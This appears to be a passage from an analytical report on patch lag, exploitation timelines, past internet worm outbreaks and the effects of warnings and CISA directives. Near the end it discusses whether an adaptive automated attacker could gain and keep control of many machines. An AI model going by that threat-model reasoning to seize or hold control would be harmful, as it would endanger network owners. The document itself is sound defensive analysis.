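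Intruders got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31 percent of the breaches where investigators knew the entry method, up from 20 percent. This method overtook stolen passwords for the first time in the 19-year history of Verizon's report. But the change may reflect Verizon's sample more than crime in general. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, put the share at 32 percent for 2025 and has ranked exploits first for six years running (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). Both companies' figures include zero-days, which prompt patching would not have stopped.

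### Steady decay and a plateau

If owners kept repairing the remaining machines at a constant rate, the share still open after t days would be

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

where h is the half-life. Verizon's 43 days is not a true half-life, but it will do as an example. With h = 43, 5.5 percent of the machines would be open after 180 days and 0.3 percent after a year. Patching would then be slow but would eventually reach nearly everyone.

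Now suppose that a share p of the machines never gets repaired, while owners repair the rest at the same rate as before:

S(t) = p + (1 − p) × 0.5^(t/h)

If p is 10 percent, 14.9 percent of the machines are still open after 180 days. After a year, 10.3 percent are, about 37 times as many as under steady decay. The median repair time rises only from 43 days to 50, so a survey that reports just the median could easily miss the neglected group, even though it makes up almost all the machines an attacker could still use after a year.

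Qualys's data look much more like the second case. The table shows the percentage of KEV instances still open at various times after CISA listed the flaw. Each year runs from November to October. The last column gives the half-life implied by the fall in the 2025 percentage since the row above.

| Days since listing | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Implied half-life, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
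| 7 | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% | |
| 28 | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% | 22 days |
| 91 | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% | 82 days |
| 182 | 25.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 13.4% | 147 days |
| 364 | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% | 317 days |

The 2022 figures are hard to compare with the rest because the KEV catalog was new that year, but in every year 60 to 71 percent of instances were still open after a week. Verizon's report suggests that this pace may be a "speed of light", or upper limit, for patching that depends on people to sort, test and approve each change.

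Repair slows greatly after the first month. Of the 527 million instances in 2025, Qualys counted about 47 million still open after a year. Fewer than 5,000 would have been open if repair had continued at the pace seen between day 7 and day 28. A single neglected server can account for dozens of instances, so the number of machines is smaller, perhaps much smaller.

Between day 280 and day 364, the open share fell only from 9.7 to 9.0 percent, and Qualys concludes that owners will not repair the remaining 47 million instances through their normal work. This conclusion is somewhat uncertain. The 47 million are 9 percent of all instances recorded in the 2025 cycle, including instances of flaws that CISA listed in the last few months, which had not yet been observed for a year. Qualys appears to have counted any instance still open when observation ended as open at day 364, which would make the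 remaining share look larger, and its decline slower, than they are. Qualys acknowledges the short observation times but expects them to make the remaining share look slightly better.

The earlier years also suggest that customers eventually close many of the instances that stay open for a long time. Of the instances still open at day 364, customers had closed 38 percent from the 2022 cycle, 44 percent from 2023 and 29 percent from 2024 by the end of observation.

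The size of the tail also depends on the method. In the main part of its study, which uses calendar years, Qualys reports that 11.9 percent of critical KEV vulnerabilities were open after 90 days in 2025. The table has 20.6 percent after 91 days. Qualys expects the change of calendar to make only slight differences, but this one is 8.7 percentage points. Both versions show a long tail, but these data don't show whether it is 5 percent or 10 percent of the total.

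### What the tail consists of

Qualys gives mostly ordinary reasons for the long tail of unpatched systems. Some systems are too important to interrupt, some have no clear owner, and some are too old to update easily. Others can be changed only at set times or can't be patched automatically. Qualys mentions forgotten servers, laptops that rarely connect to the office, and systems that staff set up without telling the IT department.

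Repair times vary widely by product. For Spring4Shell, a flaw in a framework that many business programs use, the average repair took 266 days, 5.4 times the median, because most owners patched fairly soon but a minority took most of a year or longer. The median was 530 days for a flaw in ActiveMQ, which passes messages between programs, and 232 days for one in Cisco's IOS XE, the operating system of many routers and switches.

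Routers, firewalls and similar devices at the edge of a network are a particular problem. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that organisations often install them and then forget them, and that many appear in no inventory. They also can't run the monitoring software that protects ordinary computers. Recorded repair times cover only the devices that somebody keeps track of, and the forgotten ones probably take longer to fix.

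Once a maker stops supporting a device, its known flaws no longer get patched, and the owner can only replace it or disconnect it from the internet. Many old home routers and cameras are no longer supported. On most days, NICT still sees tens of thousands of addresses infected with Mirai. That count gives a rough idea of how much neglected equipment criminals can reach over the internet, but it doesn't show how much equipment is vulnerable and uninfected.

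Flaws in industrial controllers and medical equipment stay open for other reasons. A waterworks may schedule a stop for its pump controller only once or twice a year, and a hospital may need the manufacturer's approval before it changes the software on a medical scanner. Such machines often stay in use long after support for their operating systems has ended. Careful owners put them on a separate network, but a vulnerability scanner still lists the flaw as open, so a count of unpatched devices doesn't distinguish these machines from those without a separate network.

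The tail includes professional IT products as well as old gadgets. Tenable, another company that contributed data to Verizon, sorted KEV vulnerabilities by type of product in *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). In nearly every category, more than half of the affected machines were unrepaired on average. The three worst categories were all products that professional IT staff use: software development tools, followed by virtualisation software, which runs several virtual computers on one physical machine, and tools for managing computers remotely. Tenable's averages are far higher than the 9 percent in Qualys's data, possibly because an average across vulnerabilities gives a rare product as much weight as Windows, while the most common products dominate Qualys's total.

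### When attackers begin

Patch lag matters more the sooner attackers use the flaw. The time to exploit is the time between disclosure and the first observed attack, though Mandiant counts from the release of the patch. It averaged 63 days in 2018–19, 32 days in 2021–22 and 5 days in 2023, according to SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*. prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks* gives a figure of 44 days for the start of 2021. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) reports that the average then fell to minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven days in 2025.

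A negative number means that attacks on these flaws began, on average, before the patch came out. Mandiant's average covers only vulnerabilities that attackers exploited, so it doesn't mean that criminals attack the average flaw a week before its patch.

The average also combines zero-day attacks with attacks on known flaws. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* gives two reasons for the fall to 5 days in 2023: zero-days outnumbered known flaws, and attackers became quicker to use known flaws. Of the 138 exploited vulnerabilities that Mandiant studied for that year, 97 (70 percent) were zero-days, up from 62 percent in 2021–22. A larger share of zero-days lowers the average even if attackers get no faster at exploiting flaws that already have a patch.

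The trend is real, but its steepness is uncertain. Mandiant excluded 15 vulnerabilities with unusually long delays from its 2023 average. Its 2023 sample also covered only flaws disclosed that year, so it could not include any that attackers first exploited two years later. The earlier samples covered two years of disclosures, which left more time for slow cases to appear. On the other hand, CPO Magazine's *Mandiant: 70% of Exploited Vulnerabilities in 2023 Were Zero-Days* reports that the date of the first attack is often secret, or known only to the month or quarter. Some attacks will have started earlier than the records show.

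Other companies get different results because they count different things. VulnCheck found that in 2025 attackers had used nearly a third of 884 exploited vulnerabilities on or before the day of disclosure, up from about a quarter in 2024 (longform.social, 2026). Qualys looked at 52 well-known vulnerabilities with complete timelines and found that attackers had used 29 of them, or 56 percent, by the day of disclosure. VulnCheck's catalogue is broad and includes many minor products. Qualys chose the best-documented cases and admits that these may lean towards high-profile flaws, which one would expect skilled attackers to exploit early. Unsupported products complicate the comparison further, because Mandiant excludes them when it counts zero-days, according to *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*, which matthewnichols (2024) posted on Google's security forum.

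Capable AI agents can't have caused most of the fall. The average had already halved by 2021–22, before or just after ChatGPT was released, and was down to 5 days in 2023, when language models were still poor at this kind of work. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider even 2025 to be the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. Human attackers' growing use of zero-days explains more of the fall.

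For 88 percent of the 52 vulnerabilities Qualys studied, the average organisation finished patching after attackers had started exploiting the flaw. Qualys counts each of these as a loss for the defenders. This overstates the defenders' losses, because the first attack usually hits one or a few victims, while the patching time is an average across all organisations. An organisation that patches after 20 days has lost nothing if nobody attacked it before then.

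What happens after the first attack therefore matters at least as much. At least two groups used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server software before Microsoft patched it in July 2025, and Help Net Security reports that three more began after the patches were out. Fast patching could not have helped the first victims, but it would have protected anyone attacked only by the later groups.

### More attacks on known flaws in 2026

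Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published at the end of September, has the newest figures. Monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026). Google counted 141 vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Garrity's count for the first half of the year is much larger, but it also includes older flaws.

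*Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports Google's monthly averages for exploited vulnerabilities, which rose from 10.5 in 2025 to 18 in January to August 2026. Zero-days rose from 8 to 11 of these, and the rest, newly disclosed flaws that already had a patch, rose from about 2.5 to 7. Attacks on these already patchable flaws therefore nearly tripled, growing faster than zero-day attacks, which patching can't prevent. They made up more than half of the total increase, although the numbers are small enough that a few cases would change the ratio noticeably.

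The same shift could make the average time to exploit misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers exploit zero-days an average of 15 days before the patch and known flaws an average of 20 days after it. If they use 8 zero-days and 2.5 known flaws a month, the overall average is about 6.7 days before the patch. If they then use 11 zero-days and 7 known flaws a month, and take only 15 days to exploit the known flaws, the average moves to about 3.3 days before the patch. A reader who saw only the average would conclude that attackers had slowed down, even though they were exploiting known flaws faster and using more flaws of both kinds.

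Google's researchers think AI may be part of the reason. They say attackers may now find it easier to have language models study patches and published demonstrations, and so exploit known flaws quickly, than to search for new ones. This is plausible, but the numbers alone don't establish it, because a doubling of disclosures would give attackers more known flaws to choose from even if their methods hadn't changed.

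Owners can have only days to close a flaw before attackers exploit it, as one of Google's examples shows. Hacktron AI, a research agent, found a flaw in software from BeyondTrust, and CISA added it to the KEV catalog in February 2026. Google saw one group exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure and five more groups within seven. Some of them stole data, and some installed programs that mine cryptocurrency on the victim's computers. In each of the four years that Qualys studied, its customers closed at most 40 percent of known exploited flaws within a week of their listing.

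## What past outbreaks reached, and what stopped them

Unlike criminals, who choose their victims, a worm tries the same flaw on one address after another, whether the machine there belongs to a bank or is a forgotten web server. The number of machines it infects is therefore a rough count of how many were open to that flaw at the time, including those criminals would not have bothered to attack. This makes outbreaks a better test of the hardening argument than quiet years, because in a large outbreak most of the vulnerable machines are attacked with a working exploit.

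### Why a worm spreads fast and then slows down

At first, almost every vulnerable machine that a worm reaches is still clean, so the number of infections doubles at regular intervals. Later, the worm keeps reaching machines that it has already infected. The logistic equation describes both stages:

I(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

I(t) is the number of infected machines at time t, K is the number of vulnerable machines, r is the initial growth rate, and t₀ is the time when half of the vulnerable machines are infected. Each infected machine causes new infections at the rate r multiplied by the share of vulnerable machines that are still clean. This rate is 99 percent of r when 1 percent of the vulnerable machines are infected, and 10 percent of r when 90 percent are infected. So a worm slows down as the number of infected machines approaches K, even if nobody tries to stop it.

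Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001, followed a curve of this kind. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown fitted the curve to the worm's growth, with K at 360,000 machines and t₀ at 16:00 UTC on July 19, six hours after the fast version appeared. They counted 359,104 infected addresses by midnight.

Slammer, which attacked Microsoft's database software on January 25, 2003, was much faster. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and that the worm infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. At the initial rate, it should have spread from one machine to about 75,000 in just over 16 doublings, or 2.3 minutes. Even with logistic growth, which slows as fewer uninfected machines remain, it should have reached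 90 percent of the 75,000 in about 2.7 minutes.

Most of the remaining delay came from congestion. As Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) explain in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, infected machines sent out copies so quickly that they filled their own internet connections, and each new infection had to share the capacity with earlier ones. After about three minutes, the worldwide total levelled off at about 55 million infection attempts per second. The internet then had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so each received an attempt every 78 seconds on average. If the attempts fell at random, nine in ten of the vulnerable machines still clean would have been hit within another three minutes, or about six minutes after the worm started. Some networks also collapsed under the load, which slowed the worm further there.

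The 2.3 minutes therefore holds only under ideal conditions. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a set of slides on the outbreak, reports that regular doubling lasted for only about the first 40 seconds. But congestion protected hardly anyone. People noticed the worm quickly, and many sites were blocking its traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every machine it could.

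### How far the worms got

Most counts of infected machines, including NICT's figures for Mirai, are counts of internet addresses, so a computer whose address changes can be counted several times. Between August 2 and August 16, 2001, Moore, Shannon and Brown saw about two million addresses sending out Code Red, but only about 143,000 in the busiest ten minutes. Counts over a few hours are more reliable than counts over weeks, though an office whose computers share one address may still be counted only once.

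The table covers seven well-known outbreaks. "Repair" means a patch for the main flaw, and the time shown is how long the patch had been available when the outbreak began.

| Outbreak | Repair available for | Machines reached | Share of machines | Harm | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, November 1988 | None in general use | A few thousand | About 10% of the internet | Overloaded computers across the US | Administrators disconnected machines and shared repairs |
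| Code Red, July 2001 | 23 days | 359,000 in under 14 hours | Most vulnerable servers; under 1% of the internet | $2.6 billion, including later strains | A stop date in the program |
| Slammer, January 2003 | 6 months | At least 75,000 | Over 90% of vulnerable machines; under 0.1% of the internet | Cancelled flights, failed cash machines | It ran out of targets |
| Conficker, from November 2008 | Weeks | Millions | About 0.1% of broadband subscribers in the median country, an undercount | Sales of fake antivirus software | Defenders cut off its operators; infections faded over years |
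| Mirai, from August 2016 | Often none; weak factory passwords | 600,000 at its peak | Unknown | Major internet services knocked offline | Partial clean-up; it has never fully ended |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | 59 days | A few hundred thousand locked, 2–3 million more reached | Under 1% of Windows computers | Billions of dollars; about 19,000 English hospital appointments | A kill switch |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | 105 days | No reliable count | Unknown | At least $635 million at three companies | It ran out of machines in the networks it had entered |

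The Morris figure, which MalwareTech repeats, is an estimate made at the time, not a measurement. It is also the only share in the table near a tenth of the internet, which in 1988 was a small network of mostly similar computers. The later worms reached far more machines but a much smaller share of the internet, because each depended on a flaw in particular products. Slammer infected nearly every machine vulnerable to it, but those machines were a tiny part of the internet. Variety among systems kept each outbreak small relative to the whole network, but years of constant attack had done little to harden the vulnerable machines.

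Running rare software used to offer some protection against worms. Moore, Paxson and colleagues write that attackers had seen little promise in writing a worm for a flaw shared by 20,000 machines or fewer, because each attempt was so unlikely to reach a vulnerable machine. But they calculated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect 20,000 machines in under an hour.

In five of the seven cases, the owners could have installed a patch beforehand. Conficker appeared soon after Microsoft released one, but *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that a third of all machines still lacked it a few months later, in January 2009. Patching has improved since then, but perhaps not by much, given that a fifth of the vulnerabilities in Qualys's 2025 data were still open after 91 days.

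NotPetya fits this pattern less well, because it could also use stolen passwords to reach machines that had the patch. If staff shared administrator accounts across a network, it could spread from one unpatched computer to many patched ones.

### Who had left their machines open

Code Red mainly infected the computers of home users and small businesses, though public attention went mostly to large corporations. The number of active infections rose at about 8 a.m. local time and fell in the evening, which is odd for a worm that attacked web servers, since companies leave those running overnight. Moore, Shannon and Brown suspected that many of the infected machines were ordinary office computers whose users didn't know that Windows was running a web server. Such users would have had no reason to look for a patch. Professional staff missed machines too, and the researchers found that Microsoft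 owned the networks with the most infected machines.

The best official account of a large organisation in an outbreak is the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) into WannaCry and the National Health Service (NHS) in England. The ransomware worm locked devices at 34 of the 236 trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and at 595 family doctors' practices. The health service's national IT body had sent critical alerts about the patch in March and April 2017. It had also inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack. None had passed, but the body had no power to make them fix anything.

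Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, but lacked the patch. Old, unsupported computers got much of the blame at the time. The National Audit Office adds that better-managed firewalls would have protected even the unpatched machines. It found no clear relationship between infection and the official ratings of a trust's leadership, so a well-led trust could still have missed the alert.

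The number of infected machines is a poor guide to the damage. Slammer's traffic alone blocked the connections of entire organisations. It disabled some of Bank of America's cash machines and the data-entry terminals of an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. In England, WannaCry disrupted at least 80 NHS trusts, 46 of which had not reported an infection. Many had switched off email and other systems as a precaution because central advice reached them too late. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that 19,494 were cancelled in total. Five hospital trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere.

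NotPetya's losses were concentrated in a few large companies. *WannaCry* (2017), an end-of-year review by the security company Kryptos Logic, gives estimates of at least $300 million for the courier FedEx, $200 million to $300 million for the shipping line Maersk, and $135 million in lost revenue for the drug maker Merck.

### What ended the outbreaks

Slammer stopped spreading because hardly any vulnerable machines were left to infect. Network operators' filters relieved congestion, but Moore, Paxson and colleagues found that the filters did nothing to limit the number of infections. Slammer was unusually easy to filter because few important services needed the channel it used. NotPetya spread mainly inside the networks of organisations it had already entered, and burned out there within about a day.

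Code Red stopped spreading at midnight UTC on July 19 because it was programmed to switch to attacking the White House website at that time. Its growth had already slowed, but Moore, Shannon and Brown conclude that the worm would have infected more machines without the stop date. SpaceDaily reports that the attack failed because the webmaster had moved the site to a different numerical address.

Code Red ran on a monthly cycle, so it started spreading again on August 1. It infected about 275,000 addresses in the first day, 23 percent fewer than in July. The researchers attributed the drop to patching between the two outbreaks, which makes the second outbreak a rare measurement of how much defence had reduced K. Three quarters of the original number were still vulnerable after twelve days of heavy news coverage, including predictions that the worm would return.

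Defenders were the main reason Conficker's operators lost control of the machines they had infected. Those machines looked for instructions at web addresses that changed every day. In early 2009 the Conficker Working Group, made up of companies, researchers and internet registries, began to register or block those addresses before the operators could use them. The operators responded with new versions. They regained part of the botnet in March after the group made two small errors, and in April they used it to sell fake antivirus software, which close to a million people bought. Soon afterwards they had largely lost control of the machines. In 2011, police in several countries arrested people connected with the fraud.

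Many of the devices Mirai infected still had their factory passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues) estimates that Mirai infected 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours and then held steady at 200,000 to 300,000. In November 2016, a version that attacked a flaw in home routers pushed the total to 600,000. The total had fallen to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017, for several reasons.

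Deutsche Telekom patched its customers' routers soon after the November attack, which probably explains much of the fall from the peak. Between September and February, infections fell by 98.5 percent on the network of Telefónica Colombia, by 90 percent at the Vietnamese operator VNPT and by 80 percent at Claro. These three companies account for about 30 percent of the total reduction across all networks where infections fell. Such steep drops on individual networks suggest that the companies took action, but Antonakakis and colleagues inferred this from the infection counts and had no direct evidence.

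Rivalry also kept any one criminal from controlling all of Mirai. After its author published the code, others started their own versions and competed for the same devices. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 separate groups of control servers. The original botnet was the largest in late September 2016, when it attacked the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs, but two newer ones had overtaken it by mid-October. One of these attacked Dyn, a company that helped browsers find many popular websites. Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* says that Mirai attacks on the hosting company OVH exceeded one terabit per second, then the largest on public record. A botnet could thus do severe damage in the few weeks its operator held it.

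In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud appeared in npm, a public library where programmers download ready-made JavaScript code in packages. It compromised more than 500 of the library's more than two million packages. GitHub, which runs npm, removed them and blocked uploads that contained the worm. Another version compromised several hundred more in November. One company could delete every infected package at its source, which nobody could have done with the servers infected by Code Red or Slammer. The package count may understate the harm, because many people can download a single package, and deleting it from npm doesn't clean the computers that already have it.

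### WannaCry's kill switch

It is harder to say whether skill or luck stopped WannaCry. The worm began spreading at about 8 a.m. UTC on Friday, May 12, 2017. In MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), Hutchins recalls coming home from lunch at about 2:30 p.m. British time to find reports of hospitals in trouble across the country. He obtained a copy of the malware, saw that it tried to contact a web address that nobody owned, and registered the address. He expected this to help him count infections, but the worm was built to shut itself down if the address answered. Each new copy now stopped before locking any files.

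Hutchins didn't find this out for hours. A colleague who had examined the code initially told him that registering the address had set off the ransomware, and he panicked briefly. Then he saw that another researcher had posted the opposite, and he confirmed it by running the malware with and without access to the address.

In *WannaCry Aftershock*, Mackenzie of the security company Sophos calls this a "lucky break". Kryptos Logic says it was no accident, since Hutchins had registered several thousand such addresses in the previous year as part of his job. Virus Bulletin likewise argues in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) that the practice was so common that somebody was bound to register this one.

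These accounts are compatible. Defenders routinely register such addresses and were likely to register this one, which reflects their skill. They were lucky that doing so stopped the worm, because registering an address usually lets a researcher observe an outbreak without ending it. This outbreak ended because of how the worm was written, not because of the victims' own security. The worm's creators may have wanted a way to stop it or, as Hutchins believes, may have bungled a check meant to tell whether a researcher was examining it.

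The timing of the kill switch probably mattered a great deal. WannaCry locked 34 trusts out of devices, and 29 of them were in two NHS regions. NHS England thinks these regions suffered most because the worm reached them early, before the kill switch was active. In the following months, the authorities found another 21 trusts whose systems had contacted the kill switch's address but had not locked up. Some may have contacted it as part of their own security checks, but others had probably been infected, and the kill switch had kept them from locking up.

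Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017), published two weeks after the outbreak, estimates that the ransomware disrupted a few hundred thousand systems and that the worm reached another two to three million without harming them. These estimates start from about 727,000 internet addresses, many of which sent hundreds or thousands of requests a day and so must have had several infected machines behind them. The upper end of Hutchins's more recent range of 3 million to 16 million computers is probably too high, because Kryptos Logic's figure of 14 to 16 million included repeated infections of the same machines.

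Kryptos Logic, the company that ran the kill switch, thought WannaCry could plausibly have infected tens of millions of systems without it. This projection is less certain than the counts. Many owners would have switched off or patched their machines once they saw the news, as some NHS trusts did. Still, the National Audit Office also concluded that the attack could have caused more disruption if nobody had activated the switch.

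In the first days, other criminals, some of them using Mirai botnets, repeatedly flooded the servers behind the switch's address with traffic, and Kryptos Logic's staff worked through the night to keep the servers online. Hutchins warned that the worm's creators could release a version without the check. A few versions appeared with different addresses, but researchers quickly registered those addresses, and the altered versions barely spread.

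### Infections that outlived the outbreaks

The Conficker worm kept spreading for well over a year after its operators had lost most of the botnet. Asghari and colleagues studied records from the servers that defenders had set up in place of the operators' own. In the typical country, the number of infected machines peaked around the end of 2010, which the researchers attribute to the worm running out of vulnerable machines. At the start of 2011, more than five million computers were still infected.

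After the peak, the number of computers infected with Conficker fell by 37 percent a year in the median country, halving about every 18 months. In slow countries it fell by 23 percent a year, and in the fastest by more than half. Nearly a million machines were still infected six years after Microsoft released the patch. Infections appeared to decline more slowly than people were replacing computers that ran Windows XP, which Conficker could infect. Countries with national centres that helped people clean up infected computers did no better than others.

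The leftover infections were also a sign of wider neglect. In late 2014, Asghari and colleagues compared the IP addresses of machines infected with Conficker with those of machines in GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet. About 15 percent of the GameoverZeus addresses also appeared in the Conficker records. Changing addresses may have inflated this overlap, but it was still 6 percent when they compared the lists day by day. That is far more than chance would produce, because Conficker had infected only a small fraction of broadband customers. At least some machines that Conficker had infected were therefore still vulnerable to newer attacks.

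WannaCry has lasted even longer. By December 2017 its kill switch had stopped the worm about 900 million times, and was stopping it at least 100 million more times each month. Each time, the worm had already got into a machine and contacted the kill switch's address, and many machines were counted repeatedly. Kryptos Logic found that some companies were setting up new computers from old copies of Windows that lacked the patch, and that infected machines nearby reached these computers before they could update. In July 2017, one American cloud provider accounted for 6 million contacts in two days.

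PC Gamer's *WannaCry ransomware could still wreak havoc if there’s an internet outage* reports that in a later week, almost 640,000 addresses in 194 countries contacted WannaCry's kill switch. More than two years after the outbreak, Mackenzie found WannaCry still affecting thousands of computers, and Hutchins says it still turns up in 2026. The kill switch may have slowed the clean-up, because owners have no reason to investigate an infected computer that seems to work normally.

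These remnants show how long vulnerable machines can stay online, but they don't give anyone control of those machines. WannaCry's surviving copies spread automatically, without anyone directing them. For years, machines infected with Conficker checked for instructions on servers that defenders controlled.

### Wide reach without lasting control

Past outbreaks contradict a strong version of the claim that mass compromise is infeasible. Attackers repeatedly compromised large shares of the vulnerable machines, within minutes with Slammer and within a day with Code Red, even though criminals and vandals had already been attacking the internet for years. The attackers didn't have to find new flaws or outwit skilled defenders, and usually the owners could have installed a patch.

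Today's internet may be harder to overrun. WannaCry and NotPetya are nine years old, and Windows now installs most updates automatically. Famous outbreaks are also a biased sample, since researchers seldom publish measurements of worms that fail. Moore, Shannon and Brown list several worms between 1988 and 2001 that did not spread widely. But the cameras and routers that Mirai infected rarely update themselves, and many are still in use.

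No outbreak gave anyone lasting control of the internet, or of most of a country's computers. Conficker came closest in numbers, but its operators lost control of nearly all of the botnet within about six months. This is evidence that control is harder to keep than to gain. A botnet's operator needs a channel to reach the infected machines, and defenders cut that channel off.

But most of these worms weren't written to keep control of the computers they infected. Morris was a student, and he had no use for the machines his worm took over. Slammer had no way to command infected computers. NotPetya destroyed data, which made the computers useless to the attacker as well. Their failure to hold on to the internet is therefore weak evidence of how well an attacker with that purpose would do.

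The worms were also fixed programs. Each relied on a small set of weaknesses, so K was the number of machines with those weaknesses. An automated attacker that adapted to each target might find a different way into some of the other machines, which would raise K. It might also spread much more slowly than a worm, because examining a machine takes longer than sending it a few hundred bytes, and that would give defenders more time. We can't tell from the historical growth rates which effect would be larger.

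Conficker is the only one of the seven whose creators fought at length to keep control of the machines they had infected. They released several new versions in five months, each partly in response to the defenders' actions, and exploited both of the defenders' mistakes in March 2009. The Conficker Working Group mostly kept up, with help from companies and internet registries around the world. The operators were a few people who wanted money, and they abandoned the botnet once the police were looking for them.

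## Whether being attacked leads to repair

The hardening argument holds only if attacks lead to repairs. A hospital that loses its files to ransomware might replace its old servers, and other hospitals might read about the attack and check their own. The software's maker might change the default settings. Insurers and governments might demand better protection from everyone.

Researchers cannot attack randomly chosen systems to see whether the owners make repairs, so they compare owners who received a warning, a deadline or bad publicity with owners who did not.

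### Websites that criminals had already hacked

Some owners do nothing even after a break-in. *I believe it's incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam* (Hennig, Veit and colleagues, 2025) followed 786 hacked German websites between April 2022 and November 2023. Intruders had planted hidden redirects that could send visitors from search engines to a fake pharmacy or casino, while the site looked normal to its owner. The researchers arranged email warnings to 581 owners and left the other 205 as a comparison group.

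Eight weeks later, after a reminder, 58 percent of the warned owners' sites were still hacked. Among the 467 sites that the researchers could follow closely, clean-up took about 40 to 42 days on average with a warning and 51.6 days without one. These averages apparently count a site that stayed hacked as 56 days, the length of the study, so few unwarned owners can have cleaned up their sites. The researchers did not assign owners to the groups fully at random, because they always warned schools, hospitals, doctors and lawyers.

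The researchers later interviewed 42 owners who had not cleaned up. Fourteen had missed the email or couldn't remember it, and 11 had taken it for spam. Nine didn't think the problem was important enough to act on immediately. One said that paying a programmer to spend three days searching for the fault would cost more than a new website.

A ransomware victim can't overlook the attack and bears much of the loss, so it probably makes repairs far more often. How much more often is hard to measure, because victims may have had worse security than other firms to begin with and rarely publish what they fixed.

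### Flaws that attackers are known to use

Most owners learn about attacks from what happens to others. If that leads to repair, they should fix exploited flaws sooner than equally serious flaws with no known exploitation. Edwards (2024) tested this in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, using data from Bitsight, which scans the whole internet. The data covered more than a million organisations and about a fifth of the flaws in the KEV catalog.

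Organisations took 174 days to fix half of the KEV flaws that Bitsight detected, and 621 days to fix half of the others. Part of this gap reflects severity, since nearly 60 percent of the KEV flaws had the top rating, "critical", compared with 30 percent of the rest. Among critical flaws, organisations fixed the KEV ones 2.6 times as fast as the others, compared with 1.8 times as fast among flaws rated "high" and almost the same speed among those rated "medium".

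Other differences could also explain the gap. CISA lists only flaws that have a remedy, while some unlisted flaws have none, and KEV flaws tend to be in more common software. But these differences should also have sped up repair of medium-severity flaws, and apparently did not. It seems more likely that owners respond to evidence of attacks when they already consider a flaw serious.

The effect of crime is clearer within the KEV catalog, where every flaw has a remedy and is known to have been exploited. Edwards grouped the flaws by CISA's deadline for fixing them and found that owners fixed those linked to ransomware 2.5 times as fast on average as other KEV flaws. Some of this difference may still be due to publicity, since ransomware makes the news.

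Even so, half of the KEV flaws stayed open for almost six months. That is far longer than among Qualys's customers, perhaps because Bitsight's scans also cover organisations that never bought a scanning service.

Criminals also keep adding to the work. More attacks have led to far more repair, but also to a larger backlog. In the Qualys data that Abbasi describes, customers closed about 38 million KEV instances within four weeks in 2022 and about 343 million in 2025. Over the same period, the number still open after four weeks grew from 31 million to 184 million.

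### Deadlines and insurance

From November 2021, the directive BOD 22-01 required US federal civilian agencies to fix flaws on the KEV list by a set date, usually within two or three weeks for new entries. Other organisations could read the list but did not have to act on it. Comparing the two groups therefore helps separate the effect of the order from the effect of publishing the list.

According to Edwards, the agencies fixed 63 percent more KEV flaws on time than other organisations did, an average difference of about 15 percentage points. Agencies met one-week deadlines for critical flaws 53.6 percent of the time, compared with 34.2 percent for other organisations. The order helped, though agencies still missed many deadlines.

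CISA's own figures are consistent with this. The Record's *CISA* reports that a senior CISA official, Eric Goldstein, told Congress that agencies fixed KEV flaws an average of nine days sooner than other flaws, and 36 days sooner on internet-facing systems. The share of KEV flaws left exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72 percent. SecurityWeek reports a 31 percent fall among local governments and critical infrastructure operators, which the order didn't bind.

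If the agencies would have improved by the same 31 percent without the order, 69 of every 100 long-exposed flaws would have remained, and the order would account for the further fall to 28. This is a rough estimate, because the groups started from different positions and CISA was assessing its own programme.

The improvement happened without fines. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline. CISA could also see the flaws on their networks for itself.

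In June 2026 CISA issued a new directive, *BOD 26-04* (2026), to improve on this one and an older one. It bases the urgency of a repair on four things: whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog, whether an attacker could automate every step of exploiting it, and how much control the attacker would gain. The resulting deadlines are 3, 14 or 60 days, or the next system upgrade, according to Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders*. In some cases agencies must also check whether an intruder got in before the patch. The results above come from the old directive, so they don't show whether agencies can meet a three-day deadline.

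The CISA directive doesn't directly bind contractors, but the law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) explains that agencies must review the contracts of those who support or run their systems. There is less evidence about the private sector. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025) found little data on how US government orders and warnings affect organisations.

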